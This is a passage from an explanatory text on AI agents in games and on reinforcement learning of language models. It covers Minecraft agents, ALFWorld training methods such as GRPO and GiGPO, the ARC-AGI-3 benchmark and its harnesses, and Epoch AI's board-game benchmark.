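Language-model agents mostly avoided the problem of controls by using Mineflayer, an open-source library that lets a JavaScript program control a Minecraft character. The program can read the character's position, health and inventory, list nearby blocks, and order actions such as walking to a point or digging. The library handles the movements, but the agent still has to decide what to do and in what order, and people often write down that kind of knowledge.

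Voyager (2023), an influential agent of this type, has three main parts. An automatic curriculum uses a language model to propose the next task based on the character's inventory and surroundings, such as mining stone once the character has a wooden pickaxe. The model then writes a program for the task, and the harness runs it and returns any errors for the model to fix. Programs that work go into a skill library, where later programs can call them, so a program for making a stone pickaxe can reuse one for collecting wood.

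Voyager's curriculum serves much the same purpose as the goals in ELLM, but in ELLM the agent had to learn through RL how to achieve them. Voyager accumulates experience as code in a skill library. A stored skill keeps working as well as it did at first if the surroundings are similar enough, and the agent can't forget it while learning another.

Hafner and colleagues report that Voyager got about as far through Minecraft's tools as their DreamerV3 did, but that Voyager relied on a library people had built specially for the game. So in 2023 an agent with extensive written knowledge and ready-made movements got about as far as one with no prior knowledge and simplified controls, and neither came close to the dragon.

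### Four agents and a dragon

In October 2026, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu of Google DeepMind reported a run in which AI agents killed the Ender Dragon (*A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*). They put four copies of a general-purpose coding agent into a new world, each controlling one character through Mineflayer. One paragraph of instructions about the game gave the goal of killing the dragon, with no advice on how to do it. The agents could talk in the game's chat and keep notes in a shared memory.

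They killed the dragon after 27 hours and 14 minutes. By then they had run 2,783 programs, and their characters had died 605 times. The model use would cost about $520 at the introductory price, or twice that at the standard price.

The agents were dividing up the work within ten minutes. In under two hours they had iron tools, diamonds and a portal to the Nether, well past the point where DreamerV3 and Voyager stopped. They built shelters two blocks high to collect pearls from Endermen, which teleport toward a player who looks at them but are nearly three blocks tall and can't get in. Bringing home blaze powder was harder and took more than six hours, partly because one character burned to death while carrying twelve portions.

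Finding the stronghold took some geometry. One agent threw an Eye of Ender, recorded its position every 50 milliseconds, then did the same from another place. On the map, the first eye started at (17.5, −164.5) and flew in the direction (0.324, −0.946). The stronghold therefore had to lie near

(17.5 + 0.324t, −164.5 − 0.946t)

for some distance t. The second throw gave another line of this kind. Setting the two equal gives two equations with two unknown distances, and the program solved them. The lines crossed at (432, −1376), about 1,280 metres along the first one. The portal room was 43 metres from there.

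Many human players use this trick, so the model's training text probably included it. But the model still had to turn the idea into a working program with measurements from this world. That would have been difficult for a language model that wrote only commands in words, and nothing would have led an RL agent to discover the trick.

The last stage was much less impressive. The agents opened the portal to the End after 13 hours and 17 minutes and then spent nearly 14 hours there, more than half of the run. The dragon killed their characters 69 times. About 21 hours into the run, one agent pointed out that the crystals on the pillars kept restoring the dragon to full health. It also worked out that a character could reach them by stacking dirt beside each pillar. Destroying all ten crystals took four hours and forty minutes, and the dragon died 39 minutes later.

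One of the best-known facts about the fight is that crystals heal the dragon, and Faldor and colleagues write that Gemini 4 Argon knows a great deal about Minecraft from its training. The agents could also read the dragon's internal state from the game, which human players cannot see. Their mistake looks like the problem *BALROG* found in NetHack, where models could state a rule but still failed to apply it. The agents recovered, but only after almost eight hours in the End.

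### What made the win possible

They could tolerate such a delay because dying in Minecraft undoes little progress. A character that dies drops its items but comes back at its bed, and the world doesn't reset. Portals stay open, chests stay full, and destroyed crystals stay destroyed. The team's characters each died about once every eleven minutes, which in NetHack would have ended every game near the start. Minecraft's rules gave the agents part of the advantage that Antithesis gets from returning to an earlier state.

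Having four characters also limited the damage when one drowned while carrying all twelve Eyes of Ender. Two agents told a third exactly where the eyes were and when they would disappear, and it collected them with two and a half minutes to spare.

The agents also built something like Voyager's skill library, without a harness designed for it or a self-built one like Astra's in NetHack. Nineteen minutes into the run, one agent warned the others about a fault in how Mineflayer handles crafting. A function with the fix appears in 655 of the programs, and all four agents wrote programs that include it. The programs were still unreliable, and 22% ended in an error.

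Mineflayer probably helped most. It reports exactly which blocks and creatures are nearby, even behind solid rock, and a plugin plans routes around obstacles. It also greatly reduces the number of decisions. Four people pressing keys at 20 steps per second would have made about 7.8 million choices during the run. The agents made roughly 24,000 calls to the model, over 300 times fewer, because a typical program ran for half a minute. Calling the model at every step would have made the run far too slow and expensive.

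The agents played on Easy difficulty, which weakens monsters and prevents a character from starving to death. Faldor and colleagues compare the 27 hours with a median of 45 hours for human players, but the four agents together played for 109 hours. The researchers report only their first run, which is better than choosing the best of many but leaves the success rate very uncertain. The agents also had a web search tool, but they probably relied on what the model had learned in training, since none of their programs contacted the network and their chat mentions no web source.

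Faldor and colleagues acknowledge that two hobby projects had reported killing the dragon a few weeks earlier. In one, a single Claude Opus 5 agent killed it on Normal difficulty with 37 ready-made tools for high-level actions. The other project used the Peaceful setting, where most monsters don't appear, and a world chosen for speedrunning. So a team isn't necessary if people supply more of the skills.

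### Back to the screen and keyboard

The systems that got furthest had the most help with seeing and moving:

| System | What it received | How it acted | What it knew beforehand | How far it got |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Video PreTraining | The screen | Mouse and keyboard | 70,000 hours of other people's play | Diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of ten-minute games |
| DreamerV3 | The screen | Simplified commands, faster block breaking | Nothing | At least one diamond in every training run |
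| Voyager | Text from Mineflayer | Programs | Text about the game | About as far as DreamerV3 |
| Four Gemini 4 Argon agents | Text from Mineflayer | Programs | Text about the game and about Mineflayer | The dragon, in one run |

Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models, tested how language models play using ordinary computer controls. GPT-6 Astra, the model that won NetHack, played for 141 hours in September 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes*, it got further than any other model had in the test. It then put its most valuable items in a chest, and a creeper, a monster that explodes, destroyed both the chest and the bed where its character would return after dying. Astra discovered the loss later and spent several hours only growing potatoes.

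The agent stopped working toward the long-term goal and kept repeating an easy task, growing food. Growing some food makes sense for a character that has lost everything, but doing it for hours does not. Tom's Hardware describes this as a very human loss of motivation, which is a less cautious interpretation.

The controls probably explain some of the difference between Astra's result and Gemini's. But Astra was also a different model, and it played alone, with nobody to notice the damage or hold spare equipment. The explosion was also partly bad luck. Running the same model several times with each kind of control would separate these causes.

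Other researchers train models specifically to act from pixels. DeepMind's SIMA 2 plays many three-dimensional games with a mouse and keyboard, and its developers tested it on Minecraft tasks they had kept out of its training. Faldor and colleagues cite it as an example of this harder way to play, which their own agents avoided.

*A General Goal-Conditioned Minecraft Model* (2026), from the robotics company Pantograph, describes Pan, a model that takes its goal as a picture. Pantograph trained it on internet video using hindsight relabelling, in which whatever appears later in a video becomes the goal for the earlier part. Footage of a player who meant to build a tower but dug a hole therefore serves as a good example of digging a hole. The model learns from such examples roughly how likely each situation is to lead to a given goal, without needing rewards or a record of the player's actions.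 It then learns to play from a smaller set of recordings that do include actions.

Alex, one of Pantograph's founders, says Pan was trained on about 500,000 hours of Minecraft video, seven times as much as Baker and colleagues used. Pan can fight monsters, find particular objects and build structures to match a picture, including in surroundings unlike those in its training. It can also pursue goals that it wasn't individually trained on, which the 2022 agent couldn't do on request. But a picture of a dead dragon doesn't show that the player needs pearls and blaze powder, so something else would have to break the task into smaller goals. A language model could do that, much as PaLM chose skills for SayCan's robot.

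## Household tasks in text: training the language model itself by reinforcement

In most of the systems so far, the language model's weights stayed fixed while it advised an RL agent, wrote code or chose actions. Researchers can also train the model itself by RL, so that its successes and failures change its weights. Many of these experiments use ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks that Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues (2020) introduced.

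The agent reads a short description of its surroundings and types commands such as "take spraybottle 2 from cabinet 2". It may have to put an object somewhere, examine it under a lamp, put away two objects of the same kind, or clean, heat or cool something before putting it away. Finding the object is often the hardest part, because a mug could be in any of a dozen drawers and cabinets. An invalid command produces only the reply "Nothing happens."

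There are 3,553 training tasks. Of the test tasks, 140 take place in rooms the agent has seen, with the objects moved, and 134 in rooms that never appear in training. Tests in the unseen rooms measure the same kind of generalisation gap as tests on CoinRun's new levels.

### From imitation to prompting

Shridhar and colleagues first tried RL, with a reward for completing the task, but the agent made no meaningful progress. It had to write each command one token at a time, and the chance that ten random tokens form a valid and sensible command is less than 1 in 10⁴³, compared with one in a million for the combination lock.

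The agent, BUTLER, therefore learned by imitation. A rule-based expert supplied the right action in situations that BUTLER itself had reached. The best of eight training runs completed 40% of tasks in seen rooms and 37% in unseen ones. When BUTLER could not try other wordings after a command failed, it completed only 19% in seen rooms and 22% in unseen ones.

Two years later, *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) did much better without any training on the tasks. Its prompts gave PaLM, the language model that SayCan used, one or two examples in which a person had written short thoughts between the actions, and PaLM continued in the same format. With the best prompt, it completed 71% of the tasks in unseen rooms, compared with 45% when the examples contained only actions.

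Yao and colleagues present this as outperforming imitation and reinforcement learning, but on ALFWorld they compared it with BUTLER, which had learned by imitation. The result shows that a very large language model given a few examples can outperform a small network trained on thousands of tasks. It is much weaker evidence against reinforcement learning, which had failed at the earlier stage of typing valid commands.

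The 71% result was also fragile. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) found that ReAct helps when people pick examples closely matched to the task. *Towards Autonomous Agents* (2024) reports difficulty reproducing the original results and a score of 62% with the best open model tested. According to *Runaway is Ashamed, But Helpful* (2025), even a small difference in set-up, listing the valid commands, changes success rates by roughly 10 to 20%, so ALFWorld scores from different papers are only loosely comparable.

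### How a language model becomes a policy

A policy assigns a probability to each action, and a language model assigns a probability to each possible next token. Carta, Romac and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning*, connected the two in a method called GLAM. The probability of a command is the product of its tokens' probabilities:

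P(a | p) = P(w₁ | p) × P(w₂ | p, w₁) × …

Here p is the prompt, which contains the goal, the possible actions and the last few observations, and w₁, w₂ and so on are the tokens of command a. Suppose each word is one token, and the model gives "go" a probability of 0.5 and "turn" 0.4. After "go", it gives "forward" 0.6. After "turn", it gives "left" 0.3 and "right" 0.45.

| Command | Product | Share of the total |
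| --- | --- | --- |
| Go forward | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 | 50% |
| Turn left | 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 | 20% |
| Turn right | 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.18 | 30% |

The products add up to 0.60 because the model also gives some probability to text that isn't a command. Dividing each product by 0.60 gives a policy, and the agent picks a command at random with the resulting probabilities. The agent can't type an invalid command, which removes the problem that stopped RL in ALFWorld.

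PPO then trains the model as it would any other policy. A small extra network estimates how much reward to expect from each situation. If turning right works out better than that estimate, the update raises the probability of "turn" after this prompt and of "right" after "turn". The update changes weights throughout the language model, including those that hold what it learned from text.

Carta and colleagues tested GLAM on a text version of BabyAI, the grid worlds in which Jain and Grossmann later tested hints. The agent had to go to objects, pick them up, put one next to another and unlock doors. The room also contained eight irrelevant objects. The language model was Flan-T5, with 780 million parameters.

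| Agent | Success rate | Steps of practice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flan-T5 trained with GLAM | 80% | 250,000 |
| Flan-T5 trained with GLAM | 90% | about 600,000 |
| PPO, with symbols in place of text | almost 40% | 1.5 million |
| Flan-T5's network without its pretraining | under 20% | 1.5 million |
| A standard small RL agent for text games | under 20% | 1.5 million |

The fourth row is the most informative because its agent had nearly the same network and the same practice. Of Flan-T5's pretraining, this agent kept only the word representations, and it had a separate output for each action. Pretraining therefore accounts for most of the difference.

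When the objects had names that never came up in training, the agent did as well as before. With invented names such as "faze dax", its success rate fell by only 13%. These results suggest that the agent benefited from already understanding sentences about where things were, and didn't need to know much about the objects themselves. An agent starting from scratch had to learn English and the task together.

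Changing the commands lowered success much more, because RL had tied the skill to particular words. Replacing "go forward" with "move ahead", and the other commands with similar synonyms, cut the success rate by 87%, to 12%. Translating a simple navigation task into French reduced success to 2%, below the 30% that random play achieves, even though Flan-T5 can translate simple sentences.

Reinforcement learning worked better than imitation on the task of going to an object. The model trained by reinforcement learning succeeded 82% of the time, while a copy trained on the same number of steps to imitate a perfect program succeeded 73% of the time.

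### Which of fifty steps deserved the reward?

Scoring every possible command is slow when there are many, so most later methods let the model write its reasoning and a command freely. An ALFWorld episode can then run to 50 steps and more than 20,000 tokens, with one reward at the end. This creates the same credit-assignment problem as in chess, where it is hard to tell which moves led to the result, except that each move is now a much longer piece of text.

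A common training method, GRPO, does not use a value function. The model attempts the same task several times, and the advantage of each attempt is its return minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight attempts succeed and get a reward of 1, while the rest get 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The successful attempts then have an advantage of about 1.73, and the failed ones about −0.58. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that task.

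GRPO gives every action in an attempt the same advantage, so it rewards a pointless trip to the fridge as much as finding the mug. Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* with GiGPO, a method that also compares actions taken from the same state. These comparisons need no extra attempts, because attempts at one task often pass through the same state, partly because agents return to earlier states.

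Suppose the task is to put a mug on the coffee machine, and two attempts both pass through the countertop. In one, the agent goes to the fridge, comes back, goes to the shelf, takes the mug, walks to the machine and puts the mug down on step 6. In the other, it goes from the countertop to a drawer and never finds the mug. With γ at 0.9, the returns from the countertop are:

| Action at the countertop | Discounted return | Minus the average of 0.44 |
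| --- | --- | --- |
| Go to the shelf (step 3) | 0.9³ = 0.73 | +0.29 |
| Go to the fridge (step 1) | 0.9⁵ = 0.59 | +0.15 |
| Go to the drawer (failed attempt) | 0 | −0.44 |

GiGPO combines these step advantages with the advantage of the whole attempt. Going to the shelf now gets more credit than the wasted trip to the fridge, which still gets some because it was part of a successful attempt.

On ALFWorld, GiGPO's success rate was more than 12% higher than GRPO's, with almost no extra computing time. Feng and colleagues used versions of the open model Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, far fewer than PaLM's 540 billion.

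The comparison is fair only if the matched states are the same. Later methods such as *PGPO* (2026) and *Group-Graph Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also match states by the exact text of the current observation. *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2026) points out that this text can omit progress the agent has already made. An agent may stand empty-handed at the same countertop twice, once before doing anything and once after moving an object it needed. On the second visit the agent is closer to success whatever it does next, so the action it takes there gets undeserved credit.

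### Five environments, one at a time

High scores on the training task don't show whether the model has become a better agent in general. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this with five environments: ALFWorld, BabyAI, WebShop (buying a described product from a simulated online shop), SearchQA (answering questions with a search engine) and TextCraft (crafting Minecraft items through text). They trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters using GRPO, with eight attempts per task.

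Training on easy tasks greatly improved performance on hard ones in the same environment. After training only on easy WebShop tasks, the larger model's score on hard ones rose from 17.4 to 77.5. In ALFWorld, the same approach raised its score on hard tasks from 21.4 to 89.7. The models also wasted fewer moves. Training the smaller model on easy BabyAI tasks cut the average number of turns from 10.8 to 4.2. Training on easy tasks first and then hard ones often worked better than mixing them.

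Transfer to other environments was much weaker. The table gives the larger model's average scores out of 100.

| RL training on | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 |
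| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 |

Training raised the larger model's score by an average of 41 points in the environment where it was trained and 3.4 points in the others. The smaller model gained an average of 3.3 points in the other environments. The larger model's score rose in 15 of its 20 transfers to other environments, but individual results ranged from a gain of 18 points to a loss of 18.

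Training on SearchQA helped most on WebShop, plausibly because it taught the model to search for the important details. The untrained model tended to paste the whole instruction into the search box. Training on BabyAI hurt most on WebShop. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues think the model came to rely on the list, which WebShop doesn't provide.

They also trained models on one environment after another, which usually preserved the earlier skill. A model trained on WebShop and then TextCraft scored 86.3 on WebShop and 82.5 on TextCraft. But a model trained on ALFWorld and then BabyAI scored 85.6 and 75.6, well below the 92.0 and 88.8 reached by training on each alone. Training on all five environments in turn worked about as well as mixing them.

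So RL on a language model can produce a specialist, much as RL from scratch does, but that specialist can still learn other specialities. The study covers only small models from one family, trained with one RL algorithm and little tuning. A leading laboratory can train on far more environments, and training on a wide range of tasks, which helped AdA in XLand, might help language models too.

### When practice narrows what the model tries

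RL can also make a language model less likely to find new solutions. In *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tracked the share of tasks a model solves in one attempt (Pass@1) and the share it solves at least once in eight attempts (Pass@8). RL raised both in ALFWorld and WebShop, but it did not raise both in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets.

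| Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, on Sokoban | Pass@1 | Pass@8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before RL | 16.3% | 47.3% |
| After ordinary RL | 25.6% | 34.0% |
| After RL with coordinates added to the observation | 52.7% | 53.9% |
| After coordinates, prediction training and RL | 59.8% | 69.5% |

Seven extra tries raised the model's success rate by 31 percentage points before RL but by only 8 afterwards, because the model had settled on fewer ways to play. Chen and colleagues call this exploration collapse.

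They think the problem is that the model can't make sense of what it sees. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options that would leave the model as uncertain as it is about the next token. A Sokoban board drawn in punctuation marks is very unlike the text the model learned from. Each square has 7 possible symbols, so uniform guessing would give a perplexity of 7, but the model's was 164. For ALFWorld's ordinary English descriptions, its perplexity was 6, even though the next token could be any in its vocabulary.

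The remedy, SPA, teaches the model what its actions cause before it learns to seek reward:

1. A program adds the coordinates of the player, boxes and targets to each observation.
2. The model plays, and before each action it describes the current state and predicts the next one.
3. The software replaces these descriptions and predictions with the true states.
4. The model trains to reproduce the corrected records.
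5. PPO trains it on reward as usual.

Most of the improvement in Sokoban came from the coordinates alone. Prediction training mattered much more in FrozenLake, where the agent crosses slippery ice without falling into holes. Coordinates alone raised Pass@1 there from 22.1% to 27.6%, and the full method reached 70.9%. On ALFWorld, SPA raised Pass@1 from 30.4% to 52.1% with a still smaller model, which had room for improvement.

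The model needs correct states to learn from. When it trained on its own uncorrected descriptions, Pass@1 in Sokoban was 39.2%, worse than when it was given coordinates but no prediction training. This seriously limits the method, because the true state is available in a simulator but not in a real kitchen. The knowledge also didn't transfer between games, since a model trained on Sokoban did no better at FrozenLake than an untrained one. Each result comes from a single run, but the full method beat ordinary RL with all four models tested and in all three puzzles.

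SPA's world model isn't very accurate. In Sokoban, its predictions were right 32% of the time after prediction training and 47% of the time later in RL. DreamerV3 trains its policy inside its world model, which would work poorly with that many errors, but SPA uses prediction only to give the policy a better starting point for RL.

### A language model at the root of the search

A separate network can learn the effects of actions while the language model suggests which actions to consider. *PriorZero* (Xiong, Pu and colleagues, 2026) combines the two by adding a language model to UniZero, an RL agent that learns a world model from scratch and plans with it by Monte Carlo tree search. The search starts from the current situation, called the root, and repeatedly tries sequences of actions inside the world model. It tries actions that look promising more often, and the agent favours the action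 at the root that was tried most.

PriorZero changes the probabilities that guide the search at the root:

P(a) = (1 − α) × P_world(a) + α × P_language(a),

where P_world comes from UniZero's own policy, P_language comes from the language model, and α is 0.5. Deeper in the search, only the world model's policy applies, because the imagined situations there are lists of numbers with no text for a language model to read.

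In one game of *Detective*, a text adventure, the agent kept walking north into an empty closet and back out again. UniZero's policy still gave north a probability of 0.59 and west 0.24, while the language model gave north 0.02 and west 0.95. Averaging the two policies gave 0.305 for north and 0.595 for west, so the search now favoured leaving to the west. The search could still have chosen another move if the world model had predicted a bad result from going west.

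The language model, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, is also trained, with 200 PPO updates after every 2,000 updates to the world model. The advantage of an action is the reward over the next few steps plus the world model's estimate of the reward after that, minus its estimate of the reward from the starting situation. The language model therefore gets feedback on each action without waiting for the end of a long game.

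PriorZero finished ahead of UniZero or learned faster in all four text adventures Xiong and colleagues tried, including *Zork I*. In two of the games, they also tested versions without certain parts of the design. With the language model frozen, progress levelled off early. Updating the language model from the start, before the world model's estimates were meaningful, made performance collapse in *Zork I*. Without the search, performance collapsed in both games.

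On 18 levels of BabyAI, this time with a 7-billion-parameter model, PriorZero averaged 0.82 and UniZero 0.79. On one level, with instructions about objects "next to" or "to the left of" others, PriorZero scored 0.96 and UniZero 0. That level alone would put PriorZero's average 0.05 ahead, but the reported gap is only 0.03, so UniZero must have done better on some other levels or the averages come from different runs. Acting by itself, without the search, the trained language model scored about zero on five levels with several rooms or steps, where the full system scored at least 0.90.

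### What RL means for the leading models

Developers also train the largest language models with RL. Feng and colleagues call it a crucial part of the training that led to two reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1. RL is a likely cause of much of o1's improvement on the renamed Blocksworld problems, though OpenAI may have changed other things in the model.

GPT-6 Astra, which won NetHack, and Gemini 4 Argon, which beat Minecraft's dragon, very probably had extensive RL training too, so their wins can't show what knowledge from text achieves by itself. The older results with PaLM are better evidence of that, because PaLM had learned only to predict text. It planned correctly for most of SayCan's instructions and completed most of ALFWorld's tasks, with help from examples in the prompt and, in SayCan, from learned value functions.

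RL may also have helped newer models act on what they know, which the models in *BALROG* often failed to do. Predicting text rewards a model for explaining why rotten food is dangerous, while RL in a game rewards it for not eating it. To test this, researchers would have to run the same model before and after RL, using the same harness.

In Xi and colleagues' experiment, RL raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on ALFWorld's household tasks from 26.6 to 92.0, so most of the final score came from this training. But in 2020, RL failed on these tasks with a network that had never learned to write, because the network almost never produced a valid command to learn from.

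## ARC-AGI-3 and Earthborne Rangers: games the models had not read about

Players have written about NetHack and Minecraft for years, and ordinary text often describes household tasks. A language model that does well at these games and tasks may mostly be recalling text. If recall is all that language models contribute, their advantage over agents that learn from scratch should vanish in a game nobody has written about. Disguised versions of known games test this only partly, because the strongest models often recognise the original.

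Two recent benchmarks use much less familiar games. In ARC-AGI-3, agents receive no rules and have to work them out in as few actions as possible. In EBR-bench, agents receive the full rulebook of an obscure board game and play it repeatedly, which tests whether they improve with practice.

### Abstract games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs competitions in AI reasoning, built 135 small games for *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). On each turn the agent receives a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and takes one action, such as pressing a key or clicking on a cell. Nobody tells the agent what the keys do, what the shapes are or how to win. Each game has several levels, and the first is easy enough to serve as a tutorial.

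ARC-AGI-3's designers tried to make knowledge from text useless by leaving out letters, numbers, recognisable objects such as keys, and conventions such as green for "go". The games still rely on what the designers call core knowledge, which includes simple geometry, gravity, and the idea that objects persist and collide. Dubey and colleagues found that a similar assumption, that distinct objects are worth exploring, helped people most in their platform game.

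The designers also had a test for novelty. Two games were probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions. The designers aimed for random play to solve a level at most once in 10,000 tries, with some leeway for opening levels.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level the first time they saw it. Its claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least two testers solved each one, and a typical person might well fail at some.

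The score depends on how many actions the agent uses. For each level it completes, it earns

S = min(1.15, h/a)²,

where a is the agent's number of actions and h is roughly the median among people who completed the level. An agent that needs twice as many actions as people gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the total and the last 5/15. Reasoning costs nothing, because only moves in the game count as actions.

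### A small network beats the language models

The foundation released three of the games early and held a 30-day competition in the summer of 2025, judged on three hidden games. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025), StochasticGoose won, an agent from the company Tufa Labs that used no language model. It was a convolutional network that learned through simple RL to predict which actions would change the picture, and it tried those more often. In one game it made nearly 350 useless clicks before it learned which parts of the screen responded.

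StochasticGoose won with a score of 12.58%, completing 18 levels in about 256,000 actions. The best entry with a language model scored 8.04%, completing 5 levels in about 12,000 actions. This is roughly what one would expect if language models depend on recall, but there are other possible explanations. ARC Prize concluded that some of the preview games were too easy to solve by random search, which suited an agent that learned by clicking around. Only eight entries reached the final test, so the result also depended a lot on who happened to enter.

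Language models did even worse when the full benchmark launched in March 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.40%, GPT-5.4 0.20% and Grok 4.20 0.10%. A model that matched people on the first level of one game in thirteen and failed at everything else would score about 0.5%. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.5, scored 0.43%, and Anthropic's, Opus 4.7, scored 0.18%.

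These scores did not mean that the models couldn't read the grid. Researchers built a harness while looking at three of the public games, then tried it on others. On a variant of one game, it raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. On another game, the model scored 0% with or without it. The harness evidently contained strategies that suited only some games, so *ARC-AGI-3* excludes harnesses designed for the benchmark from its official leaderboard.

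### Writing the rules down

Scores then rose quickly. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July 2026, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% soon after. GPT-6 Astra followed in September and won NetHack later that month. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, 2026) reports that the model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another on the 55 hidden games used to test commercial models.

With the second harness, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The median covers only people who completed the level, so those who got stuck don't inflate it. Once the leading models worked out a game's mechanics, they generally finished it about as efficiently as people do. ARC Prize had expected AI to need much more exploration than people even after it learned to solve the games.

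Astra's notes help explain how. In one game, it used its own shorthand to record the level, how far a hub had turned and the lengths of several coloured parts. It then listed which parts to extend or retract, in order. Other notes matched each control's position on the grid to its effect. The notes were a symbolic world model that Astra built during the game and used to plan its moves.

Astra turned such rules into programs when a different harness let it run code. For a maze-like game with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, then added programs for combat and for moving patrols. Another program compared its predictions with what happened. WorldCoder had used a similar method to correct its world model.

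Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, built a harness around this idea. The language model writes the game's rules as a program, tests the program against everything seen so far and uses it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.4% on the public games with this harness, compared with 13.3% in ARC Prize's tests. The gain is somewhat misleading, because the public games are easier than the hidden ones and anyone can study them while designing a harness. Zeng and colleagues also replayed any game that scored below 80 and kept the better result.

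Recalling facts about particular games can't explain results like these on hidden games. But text also describes how to test a hypothesis, keep track of a changing situation and write a program that searches for a route, and those methods work in games nobody has described.

Practice on similar games may have helped too. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could have a model invent thousands of puzzles in a benchmark's style, solve them and train on the reasoning that worked. In a test on an earlier ARC benchmark, Gemini 3 used the correct colour for each number although the prompt hadn't said which colours the numbers stood for, so it had probably trained on such puzzles. If Astra practised this way, it would have benefited as AdA did, which learned to adapt quickly by practising on billions of related tasks. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of language models, complains in *Hot take on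 GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that outsiders know little about how the system works. He calls its symbolic world models impressive but considers their robustness the key unknown.

### Forgetting between moves

The two harnesses differ in what the model can remember. With the standard one, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other, called the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's private reasoning from one request to the next. When the conversation gets too long, the Provider Adapter condenses the earlier part so that play can continue, a step called compaction.

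Preserved reasoning probably explains only part of the gain. When ARC Prize set Astra's reasoning effort to "none", which should leave little private reasoning to preserve, the Provider Adapter still raised its score from 35.2% to 96.7%. Keeping the rest of the conversation may therefore matter just as much.

The title of Constantin's *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (2026) overstates the harness's role. According to ARC Prize, the Provider Adapter manages memory and contains no strategies for the games. It also helps a weaker model less. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported using the same two features with GPT-5.6 Sol, which reached only 38.3%, according to The Decoder. That figure probably comes from the easier public games, since it is about three times Sol's score on them without the features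 and five times its score on the hidden games. The harness helps a model use what it has learned about a game, but the model still has to work out the game itself.

The 99.9% figure is more sensible for comparing Astra with people, because people remember their earlier moves without special arrangements. The standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, because it gives them all the same interface. François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, told The Decoder that letting companies use different settings creates "a potential parity issue", but that he accepts this if they report the settings and cost clearly.

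Later models show the same gap. The table adds results that Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reported in December.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | no figure given |

Astra's 99.9% run was efficient in actions but expensive. It cost $18,817, or about $340 per game. The people in the foundation's tests cost about $13 per game they attempted, before bonuses.

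Smaller models that run without internet access have also improved. Halfway through the 2026 competition, Tufa Labs led with a small open language model that plays by writing and running Python, according to ARC Prize. The company later won with 72.56%. A year earlier, it had won the preview without a language model.

### A board game played ten times

Most ARC-AGI-3 games take a person only a few minutes. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, chose a much longer game, Earthborne Rangers, to test whether agents learn from practice. The player explores a wilderness and completes missions. The game is obscure enough that models are unlikely to have memorised good strategies for it. It consists almost entirely of cards, so poor spatial reasoning shouldn't matter much. The part Epoch uses takes an experienced person two to four hours and has 21 objectives, which the agent has to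 discover.

In Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, an agent normally plays ten times and only the better of its last two scores counts, so it can use the first eight to experiment. The agent's weights stay fixed, and the software condenses the conversation several times during each playthrough, so notes are the agent's only reliable way to remember details.

Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported the first results, from July 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 played the game 30 times in a row, and their scores stayed roughly flat, far below an experienced player's 20 objectives. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 scored higher than models from a year before, but only because their scores were higher from the start.

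Much of the trouble came from a mechanic called fatigue. Dangers in the wilderness remove cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out. A good player deals with nearby threats before pursuing an objective, but the agents often went straight for the objective.

| Player | Fatigue per round | Rounds per day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expert | 0.6 | 15 |
| GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 | 2.1 | 7.7 |
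| Random play | 3.5 | 5.3 |

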